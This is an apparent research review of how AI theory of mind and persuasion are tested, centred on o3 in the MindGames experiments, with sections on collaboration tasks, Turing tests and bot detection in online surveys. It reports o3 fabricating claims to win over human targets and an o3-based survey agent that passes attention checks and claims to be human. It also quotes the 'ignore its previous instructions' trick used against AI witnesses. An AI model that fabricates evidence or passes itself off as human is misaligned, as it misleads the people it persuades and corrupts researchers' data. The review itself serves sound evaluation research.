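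The tie rule makes every game harder. In the AI-policy example, a persuader who has disclosed one of the two useful facts has made progress, but the bot's choice doesn't change. The rule applies to every persuader in both conditions, so it can't explain the gap between 6% and 65% by itself. It may hurt persuaders more in the hidden condition, where they can't see the scores and so won't anticipate a tie. The researchers compared games that ended in ties with games that didn't, but they used the later games with human targets, so the effect on o3's 6% is unknown. Recording the final scores and reporting how many losses were ties that included the persuader's proposal would be an easy fix.

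Together, the checks support the conclusion that o3, with the standard instructions, didn't reliably find out what the bot knew and wanted before disclosing facts. This is narrower than the conclusion about styles of thinking, and it leaves open whether o3 was able to find out.

### Newer models

The o3 in these games is the April 2025 version, and OpenAI has released several generations of models since. Moore and colleagues report no MindGames results for any newer model, but three related tests from 2026 cover parts of the task.

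In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked models to give characters particular beliefs by moving people and objects. For example, a model can make Sally believe that the marble is still in the basket by sending her out of the room before moving it. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, although its success varied more between settings than theirs did. Because the characters always obeyed and the model had nothing to ask them, the result is better evidence about the skills needed in the revealed condition, where o3 was already strong.

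*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) describes a game in which a model must decide when to ask for information. The model reads about people moving objects between containers while others come and go. One player must then name what is in a container, and a correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before the player answers, the model can ask someone, tell someone or pass. Asking or telling deducts half a point, so the model should ask only if its own information may be out of date, and tell only if its teammate is wrong.

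Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024. When they could reason before acting, the best were nearly perfect, even at recognising when they didn't know something. Without reasoning, even recent models failed to recognise this. Reasoning helped most with holding back, because models that answered immediately tended to tell people things they already knew, or to help an opponent. This is encouraging, since o3's trouble in MindGames was largely that it disclosed too much. But the test gave models a fixed choice between asking, telling and passing, much like the variant in which o1-preview won 80%, so success doesn't show that a model would think of asking in an open conversation.

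The most recent evidence is less favorable. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four models 43 planning tasks, such as vehicle routing and staff scheduling. Some facts were missing from the records, and the model could get them only by asking an operator, played by a language model calibrated on human replies. Each plan was scored by its loss, from 0 for the best possible plan to 1 for an unworkable one. GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest of the four, had an average loss of 0.03 when it received every fact at the start. When it had to ask, its first plans had an average loss of 0.60, and 58% of them were unworkable.

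GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 8.2 questions per task but had trouble working out which ones mattered. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that would change the plan and 32% to 41% of similar-sounding facts that wouldn't.

The large gap between how the model does when it is told the information and when it has to ask for it looks much like o3's. But these tasks don't involve changing anyone's beliefs, and the operator answers only questions about specific objects, so it won't answer "any other constraints?". The MindGames bot will answer a question as broad as "what do you know about the proposals?", which makes asking much easier. A model that asks eight questions per task could well win most hidden games, and rerunning MindGames with a current model would be enough to find out.

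## Putting people into the same game

Charm has no effect on the rational bot, so o3's 6% in hidden games is weak evidence of how o3 would do with a person. Moore and colleagues therefore ran MindGames twice more with human targets. In Experiment 2, the targets acted on values that the researchers assigned, and in Experiment 3, they acted on their own values. The rules for persuaders stayed the same, including the hidden and revealed conditions.

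### Playing the bot's part

For Experiment 2, the researchers recruited 152 people through Prolific and randomly assigned each one to be a persuader, a target for a human persuader or a target for o3. People kept the same role for up to five games, one for each cover story. They earned $15 an hour, plus $1 for each game in which they succeeded. Persuaders succeeded if the target chose their proposal, and targets succeeded if they made the optimal choice under their assigned values.

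Each target saw a list of the facts they knew and the values they had to act on. For example, a target might like safety, dislike fast development and be indifferent to public trust. Targets picked a proposal before the first message, and the researchers compared this initial choice with their final one. The researchers told participants only afterwards whether their partner was a person or o3.

The instructions also told targets to listen to the other player to help them choose. This matters for the results because a target who simply took the persuader's advice, which the bot never does, was arguably doing what the researchers had asked.

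Persuaders averaged 55 cents in bonuses, and targets averaged 9 cents. The optimal choice was probably the one a fully informed target would make, which is the decoy. Persuaders had a strong incentive not to mention the decoy's merits.

### Playing as themselves

In Experiment 3, targets first rated each attribute on a five-point scale, from wanting it to increase a lot to wanting it to decrease a lot. The software counted any wish for an increase as a like, any wish for a decrease as a dislike and the midpoint as indifference, then looked for a game that fitted those values. Targets could see their stated preferences throughout but did not have to stick to them. For example, a persuader could now win by convincing a target to care more about marine life, without disclosing anything about the proposals.

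Moore and colleagues report 79 participants. That probably counts only people in the games they kept, because 79 people playing at most five games each could not have played all 422 games they collected. Persuaders' bonuses averaged 76 cents.

| Persuader and condition | Experiment 2: assigned values | Experiment 3: own values |
|---|---|---|
| o3, hidden | 51% (22 of 43 games) | 43% (10 of 23) |
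| o3, revealed | 66% (23 of 35) | 94% (17 of 18) |
| People, hidden | 34% (15 of 44) | 37% (21 of 57) |
| People, revealed | 35% (22 of 62) | 54% (26 of 48) |

Every group did significantly better than the 7.5% chance threshold, but that threshold is too low for human targets because people's answers can drift without any persuasion. Neither experiment had a control conversation to measure this drift.

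In Experiment 2, o3 outperformed human persuaders in the revealed condition. Its lead remained significant after correction for testing several hypotheses, and it held when the researchers put back the finished games they had excluded. o3 also led in the hidden condition, but not significantly after correction in either analysis. People had clearly beaten o3 in hidden games against the bot, but they did not keep that advantage against human targets. The panel made no significant difference to either kind of persuader.

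Experiment 3's results are harder to interpret because some depend on which games are included. The jump from 43% to 94% when o3 could see the panel was significant in the main analysis, even after correction, but not when the researchers included all finished games. The panel also seemed to help o3 more than it helped people, but this difference was not significant after correction or with all finished games. o3's lead over people in the revealed condition narrowly missed significance after correction in the main analysis (p = 0.051). With all finished games, o3 was significantly ahead in both the revealed and hidden conditions.

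In both analyses, o3 persuaded at least as well as people did. The analyses differ on whether o3 benefited from knowing its target's mental state, which is a central question in a study of theory of mind.

Each cell also contains few games. If the games are treated as independent, the 95% interval is about 74% to 99% for o3's 17 wins in 18 games (94%), and about 26% to 63% for the 10 wins in 23. The same person could play several games, so the games weren't fully independent and the real uncertainty is probably larger.

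### Replaying the conversations on the bot

o3's success in hidden games rose from 6% in Experiment 1 to 51% in Experiment 2. The rise could have come from the change of target from a bot to people, or from changes in o3's messages, since people talk differently from the bot and o3 responded to what they wrote.

To separate them, Moore and colleagues worked out which proposal the bot would have chosen after each conversation. They applied the bot's scoring rule to the facts the persuader had disclosed, using that target's values and starting knowledge. Because the messages are identical in both cases, any difference between the person's choice and the bot's comes from the target.

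| Persuader and condition | Success with the live bot | Success on replay | Success with role-playing people |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, hidden | 6% | 2% | 51% |
| People, hidden | 29% | 2% | 34% |
| o3, revealed | 65% | 17% | 66% |
| People, revealed | 22% | 0% | 35% |

If o3 had learned more from human targets and used that to choose better facts, those facts would have worked on the bot too. But the facts it chose would have worked on the bot in only one hidden game (2%). The rise to 51% therefore came from how the human targets responded, not from o3 choosing better facts.

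Human persuaders did change what they said when the target was a person. In the hidden condition, their success rate was 29% with the live bot but 2% when their messages to people were replayed to the bot. They still won 34% of their games with people, because people accepted arguments that the bot would have ignored.

o3's revealed games are the best advertisement for the method. o3 won 65% with the bot and 66% with people, so someone comparing only those scores would conclude that the change of target made no difference. In fact, the bot would have gone along with o3 in only 17% of the conversations that o3 had with people. o3 got the same score by a largely different route.

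A replay can't show whether the persuader could have won over a live bot. A live bot that still preferred proposal C would have said so when asked, and the persuader could have tried another fact. A person who agreed after three messages gave the persuader no reason to disclose more. A low replay score therefore means only that the disclosed facts didn't justify the switch.

GPT-4o's labelling errors affect the replay too. Some wins in the replay were probably counted as losses because GPT-4o missed a fact, but such errors are unlikely to explain a drop from 51% to 2%.

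### Why people were easier to win over

People volunteer information. For example, a target might reveal a preference by asking which option is best for the environment. o3 asked the bot an average of 4.7 questions per hidden game and asked role-playing people almost none, yet the people revealed roughly as much about the proposals as the bot had. Because people volunteered information, the hidden condition became more like the revealed one, where o3 was already strong.

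Volunteered information can't be the whole explanation, because a persuader who used it to choose the right facts would have done well on replay. Whatever o3 learned from its targets, it mostly didn't use it to choose facts.

In Experiment 2, people chose differently from the bot in 39% of games. In about half of those (20% of all games), the two choices tied, scoring equally on the facts the target had. The bot keeps its earlier choice in a tie, but the researchers did not give people this rule. A target who sees no difference in value between B and C may as well pick the one the other player wants.

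Persuaders won 82 of the 184 games with people, compared with about 8 on replay. This gain of about 40 percentage points roughly equals the share of games in which people and the bot disagreed, so nearly every disagreement must have favored the persuader.

The other 19% of games are more puzzling. The person in these games made a better choice for themselves than the bot would have, judged by the assigned values and all nine facts. The reverse almost never happened. Moore and colleagues infer that o3 did not succeed by exploiting human error, and note that the persuader's proposal was sometimes better for both players than the target's first choice.

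This is reassuring about the outcomes, but it is weaker evidence about the targets' reasoning. Unless there was a tie or GPT-4o missed a disclosure, a person who chose differently from the bot picked an option that looked worse on the known facts and only happened to turn out better.

The payoffs make it easy for a target to outdo the bot without a good reason for their choice. In the AI-policy example from Experiment 1, the full scores are 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. A target who has learned nothing useful should stay with C. A target who moves to A only because the persuader sounds confident scores 1 instead of 0 and counts as having outdone the bot. Targets in Experiment 2 could have been moved by poor arguments and still never have chosen worse than the bot.

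The published transcripts contain many arguments that the bot would have ignored. In one game about school lunches, a role-playing target favoured A because it was good for animals and kept plenty of choice. o3 replied that the extra dishes would waste 15–20% of the food and that too much choice leads children to eat badly. Neither claim appears in the game's information, and o3 seems to have made them up. The target switched to B. In another game with the same cover story, o3 used similar arguments about queues and leftovers, but that target did not change their mind.

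Human persuaders could also win while telling the target very little. In a revealed game about AI policy, the persuader told the target that C would have no effect on public trust and that B's effect on trust was "a concern". The target agreed to C, even though a fact about no effect is worth zero points to the bot and the persuader never said what B's effect would be.

In Experiment 3, persuaders may also have changed what their targets valued. Moore and colleagues favour this explanation because the gap between real and replay success was wider than in Experiment 2. With both conditions combined, human persuaders won 45% of games and would have won 4% on replay, while o3 won 66% and would have won 12%. The gap grew from 34 to 41 points for people and from 49 to 54 for o3.

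These increases are small for samples of this size, and the scoring could also explain them. The replay gives every like the same weight, so someone who cares a lot about the oceans and slightly about local jobs will sometimes choose differently from the bot even if their values haven't changed. Giving targets the survey again after the game would help show whether their values had changed.

Moore and colleagues also suggest that o3 succeeded by flooding its targets with information, but the evidence for this within the games is poor. In the hidden games of Experiment 3, o3 disclosed 5.1 facts per game, about twice as many as human persuaders did. However, when the researchers controlled for the type of persuader and the condition, the number of different facts disclosed made no detectable difference in either experiment, and in Experiment 2 longer messages went with fewer wins.

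Larger studies do find that volume matters. In the policy chats, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation. The average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across 13 groups of conversations, and the number of accurate claims alone explained 75%. After accounting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

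The results may be compatible, because the two teams counted different things. A disclosure in MindGames is one of nine official facts, so the food-waste figure o3 invented doesn't count. That figure would count as a claim in the policy chats, where false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Counting every factual claim in the MindGames transcripts, true or false, would show whether making more claims helped o3.

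### The games that didn't count

Moore and colleagues kept 184 of the 413 games they collected in Experiment 2. Another 47 were unfinished, often because someone disconnected, and the researchers excluded 182 because the target's first choice did not fit the assigned values. In Experiment 3 they kept 146 of 422 games. There, 52 were unfinished, and they excluded 224 because the target's first choice did not fit the survey answers.

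This rule makes sense because a target who misreads their role may start out favoring the persuader's proposal, and the persuader then wins by doing nothing. More generally, evaluators assign values so that they know what the target wants, and they no longer know this if the person isn't playing the role.

The rule is meant to select people who read the list of facts, keep track of what they are supposed to like and add up the scores correctly. These people resemble the bot more than the average participant does, so it is more striking that they differed from it so often. But the results may not apply to people who skim the instructions.

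The filter is leaky, however. There are only three proposals, so a target who picks at random passes a third of the time. Suppose that a share *c* of targets follow their values and everyone else guesses. In Experiment 2, 184 of the 366 finished games passed, or 50%, so

*c* + (1 − *c*)/3 = 0.50

which makes *c* about 0.25. On this rough model, only a quarter of targets followed their values, and half of those who passed had guessed. Guessers have little reason to stay with their first choice, and some would have drifted to the persuader's proposal whatever anyone told them.

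In Experiment 3 the filter worked unevenly. Targets paired with human persuaders passed it in 51% of finished games, while targets paired with o3 passed in only 25%, which is worse than guessing. Targets made their first choices before reading any messages, so o3 can't have caused the difference. A few people who each played several games may have caused it. The software may also have contributed, because it used the first available game when it couldn't find one that fitted a target's survey answers.

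The 94% win rate (17 of 18 games) comes from the study's most heavily filtered cell, where the researchers excluded 65 of 83 finished games. Those exclusions are a better reason to distrust the result than the small sample alone.

Putting all the finished games back would be an imperfect fix, because some of those targets may have wanted the persuader's proposal from the start. A better rule for a study of persuasion would exclude only those targets and keep everyone else, including people whose reasons for their first choice are unclear.

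For a role-play study, it is better to screen people before the experiment starts. Slater and colleagues did this by requiring human participants to first pass two simple versions of their belief-planning task. An evaluator running MindGames could give each target a practice round with new values and admit those who choose correctly several times in a row, which is hard to do by guessing. The evaluator should still report how many people failed, because the result applies only to people who can play the role.

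### Persuasion without planning theory of mind

Moore and colleagues conclude that persuasion can succeed without planning theory of mind. They base this on o3, which failed when it could win only by finding out what the target knew and wanted, but then persuaded people while hardly asking them anything. The facts it told those people would rarely have moved a target who responded only to relevant facts, so o3 must have persuaded them in some other way.

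This is convincing as a claim about what these games required, and evidence from the human persuaders also supports it. Some people had shown against the bot that they could ask questions, plan and disclose selectively. With human targets, persuaders mostly didn't do these things, yet they won slightly more often.

The human results also show why Experiments 2 and 3 can't establish that o3 lacks a planning theory of mind. People scored as badly as o3 on replay, and nobody would conclude that they lack one. Only the games with the live bot provide evidence about o3's ability, and even there, a model's behaviour may depend on what it expects from its partner. When Moore and colleagues described the target to o1-preview as an automated system in the 2025 study, without words such as "think" and "believe", o1-preview asked for everything the target knew and valued in more games than before.

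The replay also misses some kinds of social understanding. In one revealed game of Experiment 3, the target mentioned that the health of the oceans mattered most to them. o3 replied that B was then the obvious choice and argued that A would damage marine habitats. o3 fitted this argument to what the target wanted, and a human who did the same would get credit for listening, but the replay counts only any official facts the argument contains.

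Other research suggests that tailoring arguments to the person adds little to political persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people. In some conversations the AI had personal information about the participant, such as their starting opinion and their written reasons for it, much like the panel in the revealed condition. Personalisation added 0.43 percentage points on average. Instructing the AI to provide facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with telling it only to be as persuasive as it could.

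The policy chats produced a similar result for human persuaders. The persuaders reported relying more on stories, their partner's values or listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations, and Hackenburg and colleagues found those conversations no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. This evidence is weaker because the persuaders chose their own approach and described it themselves.

The conclusion would be doubtful if o3's success with people depended on knowing about the particular target. The increase from 43% to 94% suggests that it might, since the two conditions differ only in the panel. If the increase is real, o3 made good use of what its targets knew and valued, and "without theory of mind" would poorly describe how it won those games. However, the increase disappears when the excluded games are added back.

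A better test would show o3 a panel with another target's knowledge and values in a random half of the revealed games, without telling o3. If o3 won just as often with the wrong panel, its success couldn't depend on understanding the person it was talking to. A large drop would mean that o3 was tailoring its case to the target, which would count heavily against the researchers' conclusion, at least when the persuader is shown what the target knows and values. The wrong panel would have to differ from the right one in ways that change which facts are useful, and each group would need far more than 18 games.

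Moore and colleagues propose having the same human persuaders play against the bot and then try to persuade real targets. If the people who were best at questioning the bot were also best at changing minds, planning theory of mind would matter more to persuasion than these experiments suggest. The link would have to remain after accounting for general ability, because careful readers who write well might do better at both.

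## Testing social understanding in games, shared tasks and conversation

In MindGames, o3 hardly had to question its human targets because they volunteered so much information. Helpful partners can also distort tests that don't involve persuasion. If a robot drives straight down a narrow corridor and people step around it, a count of collisions will make the robot look considerate.

An evaluator who tests an AI with a live partner therefore has to determine which one adapted to the other. In some tasks the AI can succeed only by anticipating its partner, but in many others a patient partner can do all the adapting.

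### Taking turns in a repeated game

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) used a coordination game called the Battle of the Sexes. Two players each choose football or ballet without seeing the other's choice. They score only if their choices match, but they prefer different options.

| | Partner chooses football | Partner chooses ballet |
|---|---|---|
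| AI chooses football | AI 10, partner 7 | Both 0 |
| AI chooses ballet | Both 0 | AI 7, partner 10 |

Suppose both players chose football in the last round, and the AI suspects that its partner now expects a turn at ballet. If the AI puts the chance that its partner will choose ballet at *p*, football will earn the AI 10(1 − *p*) points on average and ballet will earn it 7*p*. Ballet is the better choice once *p* is above 10/17, or about 59%, so the AI has to predict what its partner will do in order to choose well.

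People often settle into taking turns, which earns each player 85 points over ten rounds. But if the AI always picks football and its partner gives in every time, the AI gets 100 points and the partner gets 70. The players match in every round either way, so the match rate can't show whether the AI considered its partner.

Akata and colleagues first paired GPT-4, OpenAI's main model in 2023, with a program that alternated between two options. GPT-4 kept choosing the one that earned it more points, so the two matched in only half the rounds. Yet it correctly predicted the program's next move from the fifth round on when asked. When the researchers had it make a prediction before each choice, it began to take turns and matched in 80% of rounds. The program never adapts, so the improvement must have come from GPT-4.

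The researchers then had 195 people play ten rounds of this game and ten of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. Participants knew they might face a person or an AI, but all of them played GPT-4. They were randomly assigned to a version that made predictions before choosing or one that didn't. In the football and ballet game, people who played the predicting version made the same choice as it more often and scored about 0.7 points more per round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, joint cooperation rose slightly, but participants' scores didn't detectably change.

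Random assignment shows that the predictions caused these gains, but they may have done so partly because people changed how they played in response to GPT-4. Someone who sees GPT-4 give way once, for example, may start taking turns too. Reporting both players' points and who gave way first would be much more informative than the match rate alone.

### How people play when they know it's an AI

People also adjust to what they think an AI is like, sometimes before it has done anything. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play a guessing game in groups of three. Each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to the target, two thirds of the group's average, wins £3. The average can't exceed 100, so the target can't exceed 67. If nobody guesses above 67, the target can't exceed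 44, and so on down to zero. A player who expects everyone else to follow this reasoning to the end chooses zero.

The students' average guess was 29 against two other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The share who chose zero rose from 4.2% against other students to 15.3% (11 people) against the models. Six of the 11 said the models would reason their way to zero, and four expected the models to cooperate by sharing the prize.

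The students were wrong about these models. The researchers had already collected the models' answers, and both models had picked 50, so any guess below 50 would have won. The students didn't see the models' choices until the end, so they played differently because of what they believed about AI.

The size of the shift is uncertain because every student played against people first and may have kept thinking about the game. In one session, students played the three-player game against people before any of its variants, which left the most room for such learning. Without that session, the difference in average guesses fell to 4.1 points and was no longer significant.

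A larger experiment by Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found that people showed less fairness, trust, cooperation and coordination in two-player games when ChatGPT made their partner's decisions. An AI's score in a trust game therefore partly reflects players' opinions of AI if they know they are playing with one. To compare an AI fairly with a human, researchers should tell participants the same thing about both partners.

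### Sharing a kitchen

A shared task gives players many more chances to help each other than a game with simultaneous choices. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a virtual kitchen based on the video game Overcooked, in which a person and an AI each control a chef and fill burger orders against the clock. The team earns 15 to 25 points per burger and loses 10 for a wrong or missed order.

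The AI combined GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, with fixed rules. One version also had a "theory of mind" module. At regular intervals, the module reviewed the game so far, wrote a short description of the partner's habits and suggested how the AI could adapt to them. For instance, if the partner preferred preparing ingredients, the AI could focus on serving.

Zhang and colleagues first tested both versions with a rule-based teammate. The AI averaged 136 points with the module and 115.5 without it. They call this a significant improvement, but each version played only ten games and the scores varied a lot. A standard t-test on their figures gives a p-value of about 0.12, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

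With 68 human partners, the module made no significant difference to the team's best score. When nobody could send messages, teams averaged 181 points with the module and 177 without it. When only the person could send messages, teams did slightly worse with the module, averaging 169 points compared with 176 without it.

One explanation is that people did the coordinating themselves. Participants reported watching the AI's actions to guess what it was doing, then adjusting their own. This was easy in the kitchen because either chef could complete an order alone, and they needed to cooperate mainly to avoid blocking the aisles or making the same burger twice. An AI that ignored its partner could still do well if the partner adapted to it.

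It's also possible that the module never helped much. A few hundred more games with the rule-based teammate would be easy to run and would help decide between the two explanations. If the module clearly raised scores in those games but still not in games with people, human adaptation would be the more likely explanation.

Participants did feel that the AI with the module understood them better, although they didn't know which version had it. This matters if the aim is to build a pleasant teammate, but it isn't evidence of better teamwork. Most participants who could send messages sent fewer than one per game, and teams with two-way messaging scored lowest.

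### Separating the person's ability from the AI's contribution

When a person and an AI solve a problem together, their joint score depends on the person's ability, the AI's help and the difficulty of the problem. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) separated these effects using data from 667 people who solved reasoning tasks both with and without an AI.

They used an item response model, a method that exam boards use to compare candidates who answered different questions. In its simplest form, the chance that someone with ability *a* correctly answers a question of difficulty *d* is

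P = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *d*))

Riedl and Weidmann estimate two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with an AI. An invented example shows why the model needs both abilities and the difficulty. Ana's ability is 0 alone and 1.5 with the AI, while Ben's is 1 alone and 2 with the AI.

| | Alone | With the AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, hard question (*d* = 1) | 27% | 62% | 35 points |
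| Ben, hard question (*d* = 1) | 50% | 73% | 23 points |
| Ana, easy question (*d* = −2) | 88% | 97% | 9 points |

Ben and the AI have the best joint score on the hard question, but Ana gains more from the AI. On the easy question, the same AI seems to help Ana much less, but only because she would usually have been right without it. An evaluator who looked only at joint scores would therefore credit the AI with Ben's ability. Looking only at raw gains would lead an evaluator to mistake an easier test for a less useful AI.

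In the real data, GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker open-weight model, raised it by 23. *Your smartest employees might be your worst AI collaborators* (2025), a blog post about the study, reports that GPT-4o alone was 71% accurate and Llama alone was 39% accurate. The models' accuracy thus differed by 32 points, but the improvement they gave people differed by only 6. People may have caught Llama's mistakes, or already known the answers to many questions that it got wrong.

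Riedl and Weidmann also found that people who were better at inferring and adapting to others' perspectives did better with an AI, but no better alone. Researchers can't randomly assign theory of mind, so another trait might explain the link. That trait would have to help only when people work with an AI, which rules out general problem-solving ability.

So the same AI will look more capable when its partners are good at working out what it needs to know. None of this shows that the AI understood its partners. A calculator would also raise people's scores on an arithmetic test, especially for people who knew what to type in.

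### Agreeing on what to call things

Some tasks give a partner less chance to compensate. In a reference game, one player (the director) describes an object and the other (the matcher) has to pick it out from a set of similar ones. The objects have no obvious names, so the players have to invent some. A director may first describe an object as "the wide one with a dark rim and a handle that looks a bit loose", and by the third round both players may call it "loose handle".

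In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) had pairs match 12 baskets in each of four rounds, chatting as much as they liked. Each role was played by either a person or OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Pairs were scored on the share of baskets the matcher put in the right place, and their scores should improve if they build on earlier rounds.

| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Average change in accuracy per round |
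|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | +4.0 points |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | −1.1 points (not significant) |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | −15.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | −5.3 points |

Pairs of people became more accurate while using about 75 fewer words each round. When GPT-5.2 directed a person, the pair got much worse, even though the person could ask questions. People can adapt only so much, at least when the other player controls the descriptions.

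The wording of GPT-5.2's descriptions suggests what went wrong. Its descriptions for human matchers shrank about as quickly as those in the all-human pairs. But people kept reusing words from the previous round at a steady rate, while GPT-5.2 reused fewer and fewer, and a short name only works if the partner has heard it before. The researchers had instructed GPT-5.2 to be concise, so it may have shortened its descriptions without building the shared understanding that lets people be brief.

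The result may not apply to the best current models. OpenAI has since released stronger ones, and Zeng and colleagues turned off GPT-5.2's built-in reasoning to keep the chat quick, though their prompt asked for some reasoning before each message.

Jones and colleagues (2026) found something different with tangrams, abstract figures made from simple shapes. Pairs of AIs improved until they were nearly perfect and outdid pairs of people, according to *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (2026). Mixed pairs of a person and an AI still did poorly. That paper tests whether prompts and model versions explain the conflicting results, but the tasks also differed. In the tangram study, players swapped roles each round and learned whether each pick was right, but couldn't chat.

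Two copies of the same model can succeed in a reference game without adapting to each other, because they're likely to describe a shape in the same way without negotiating. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) reports that AI agents can succeed in these games without forming the partner-specific names that people use.

Changing partners halfway through would test this more directly. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) notes that a name agreed on with one partner can slow down or confuse another. An AI that keeps track of its partner should therefore go back to a full description when a new person joins. If it uses a short name like "loose handle" with the newcomer, it has kept track of only the baskets.

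### Telling a person from a machine

In a Turing test, a human interrogator chats with two witnesses at once, one human and one AI, and then has to say which is human. The AI's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picks it as the human. A rate of 50% means that interrogators do no better than chance.

An interrogator who meets only one witness can be fooled just by assuming that most people online are human. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a one-witness version with over 1.5 million players, who were right in 68% of games overall but only 60% of games against a bot. When the interrogator meets both a human and an AI, that assumption doesn't help in choosing between them.

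In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran 1,023 five-minute games with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 Prolific workers. The participants took turns as interrogator and witness. The researchers prompted some of the models to act like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture.

| AI witness | Win rate with undergraduates | Win rate with Prolific workers |
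|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% |

With the persona, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more often than they picked the actual human. The evidence that Llama passed with undergraduates is weaker. Undergraduates picked Llama as the human in 45% of 108 games, which Jones and Bergen count as a pass because it isn't significantly below 50%. But the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 55%, so over many more games undergraduates could identify the human correctly nearly two thirds of the time.

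An AI needs some idea of how people expect a human to sound in order to pass, but a prompt can supply it. The researchers chose the persona after testing five prompts on seven models, and without it GPT-4.5's overall win rate fell from 73% to 36%. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. A passing score is therefore poor evidence that an AI models the particular person it's talking to, though it is good evidence that the AI can play a human.

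The interrogators also made the test fairly easy. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in 50%, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least effective strategies. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a known trick, such as telling the witness to ignore its previous instructions. Those interrogators may have been more skilled, so a follow-up study should assign strategies at random.

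Rathi, Bergen and Jones point out in *Judging the Judges* that the test also evaluates the interrogator. Undergraduates did better than Prolific workers against all six AI witnesses. They asked more logic and maths questions, while Prolific workers more often asked about emotions or tried to get the witness to say something taboo. But undergraduates were more accurate with all but one strategy, so their choice of questions can't fully explain the gap. UC San Diego suggests that the undergraduates could draw on shared campus knowledge.

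Another possibility is that the undergraduates were easier to recognise as human. Each group supplied both its own interrogators and its own human witnesses, so a Prolific interrogator could have lost the game because a bored Prolific witness typed "idk". Having students question Prolific workers, and vice versa, would separate the two effects.

Jones and Bergen also ran a 15-minute version with 205 Prolific workers, in which conversations had nearly three times as many messages. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, and interrogators still picked it as the human at least half the time. Extra time doesn't seem to be enough for people to detect a good imitation.

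*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) tested in Finland whether a less widely spoken language helps judges tell a human from an AI. The judges identified the two correctly in 17 of 36 games, got 16 wrong and were undecided in three. The model met the researchers' criterion for passing, but with so few games, the judges' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 31% to 64%.

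## Running persuasion conversations with human targets

People often can't tell an AI from a person in a text chat, so an evaluator can assign targets to an AI or a human persuader without telling them which. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) designed the policy chats this way. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 targets. Their procedure is a good model, though a few steps could be improved.

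### Recruitment

The Prolific targets were fluent in English and earned about £12 an hour. Human persuaders had to be online at the same time as the targets, so the sessions ran in a four-hour window each day. In the first three experiments, targets could return for another session on a different issue. This makes sessions easier to fill, but returning targets know the routine and may guess what the researchers are testing. The AI's lead over human persuaders also held in targets' first sessions, so returning targets alone don't explain it.

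Evaluators now also have to check that their targets are human. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that fills in online surveys. It runs on o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, plays a character with a set age, income and education, and types its answers key by key, with typos. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch people who aren't reading. When asked to type 17 if human or the first five digits of pi if a language model, it typed 17 every time. The agent could also infer what the researcher hoped to find and answer accordingly, which would be especially damaging in a persuasion study, where the hoped-for result is easy to guess.

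An AI agent can pass one survey more easily than it can work on a survey platform for months without being noticed. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reply to Westwood* that an agent would also need a credible account history, while platforms watch for suspicious devices and patterns of behaviour. They distinguish agents that complete whole surveys from people who ask a chatbot for help. One of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound. Researchers have since measured the two separately.

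In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) looked for AI agents on seven platforms. They first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and kept the five that worked, because a test that ordinary people fail can't identify AI. On Prolific, 6% of respondents failed at least one of the five, which wasn't significantly more than the 2.4% who failed in person. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 41% failed at least one. One agent, whose designer knew the tests in advance, escaped detection, but it took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. Surveys will lose the protection of that high cost if agents become cheap enough.

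Prolific paid for another study, which flagged under 1% of responses on 12 platforms and about 16% on Mechanical Turk. In Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Westwood objects that nobody outside Prolific can test its detector.

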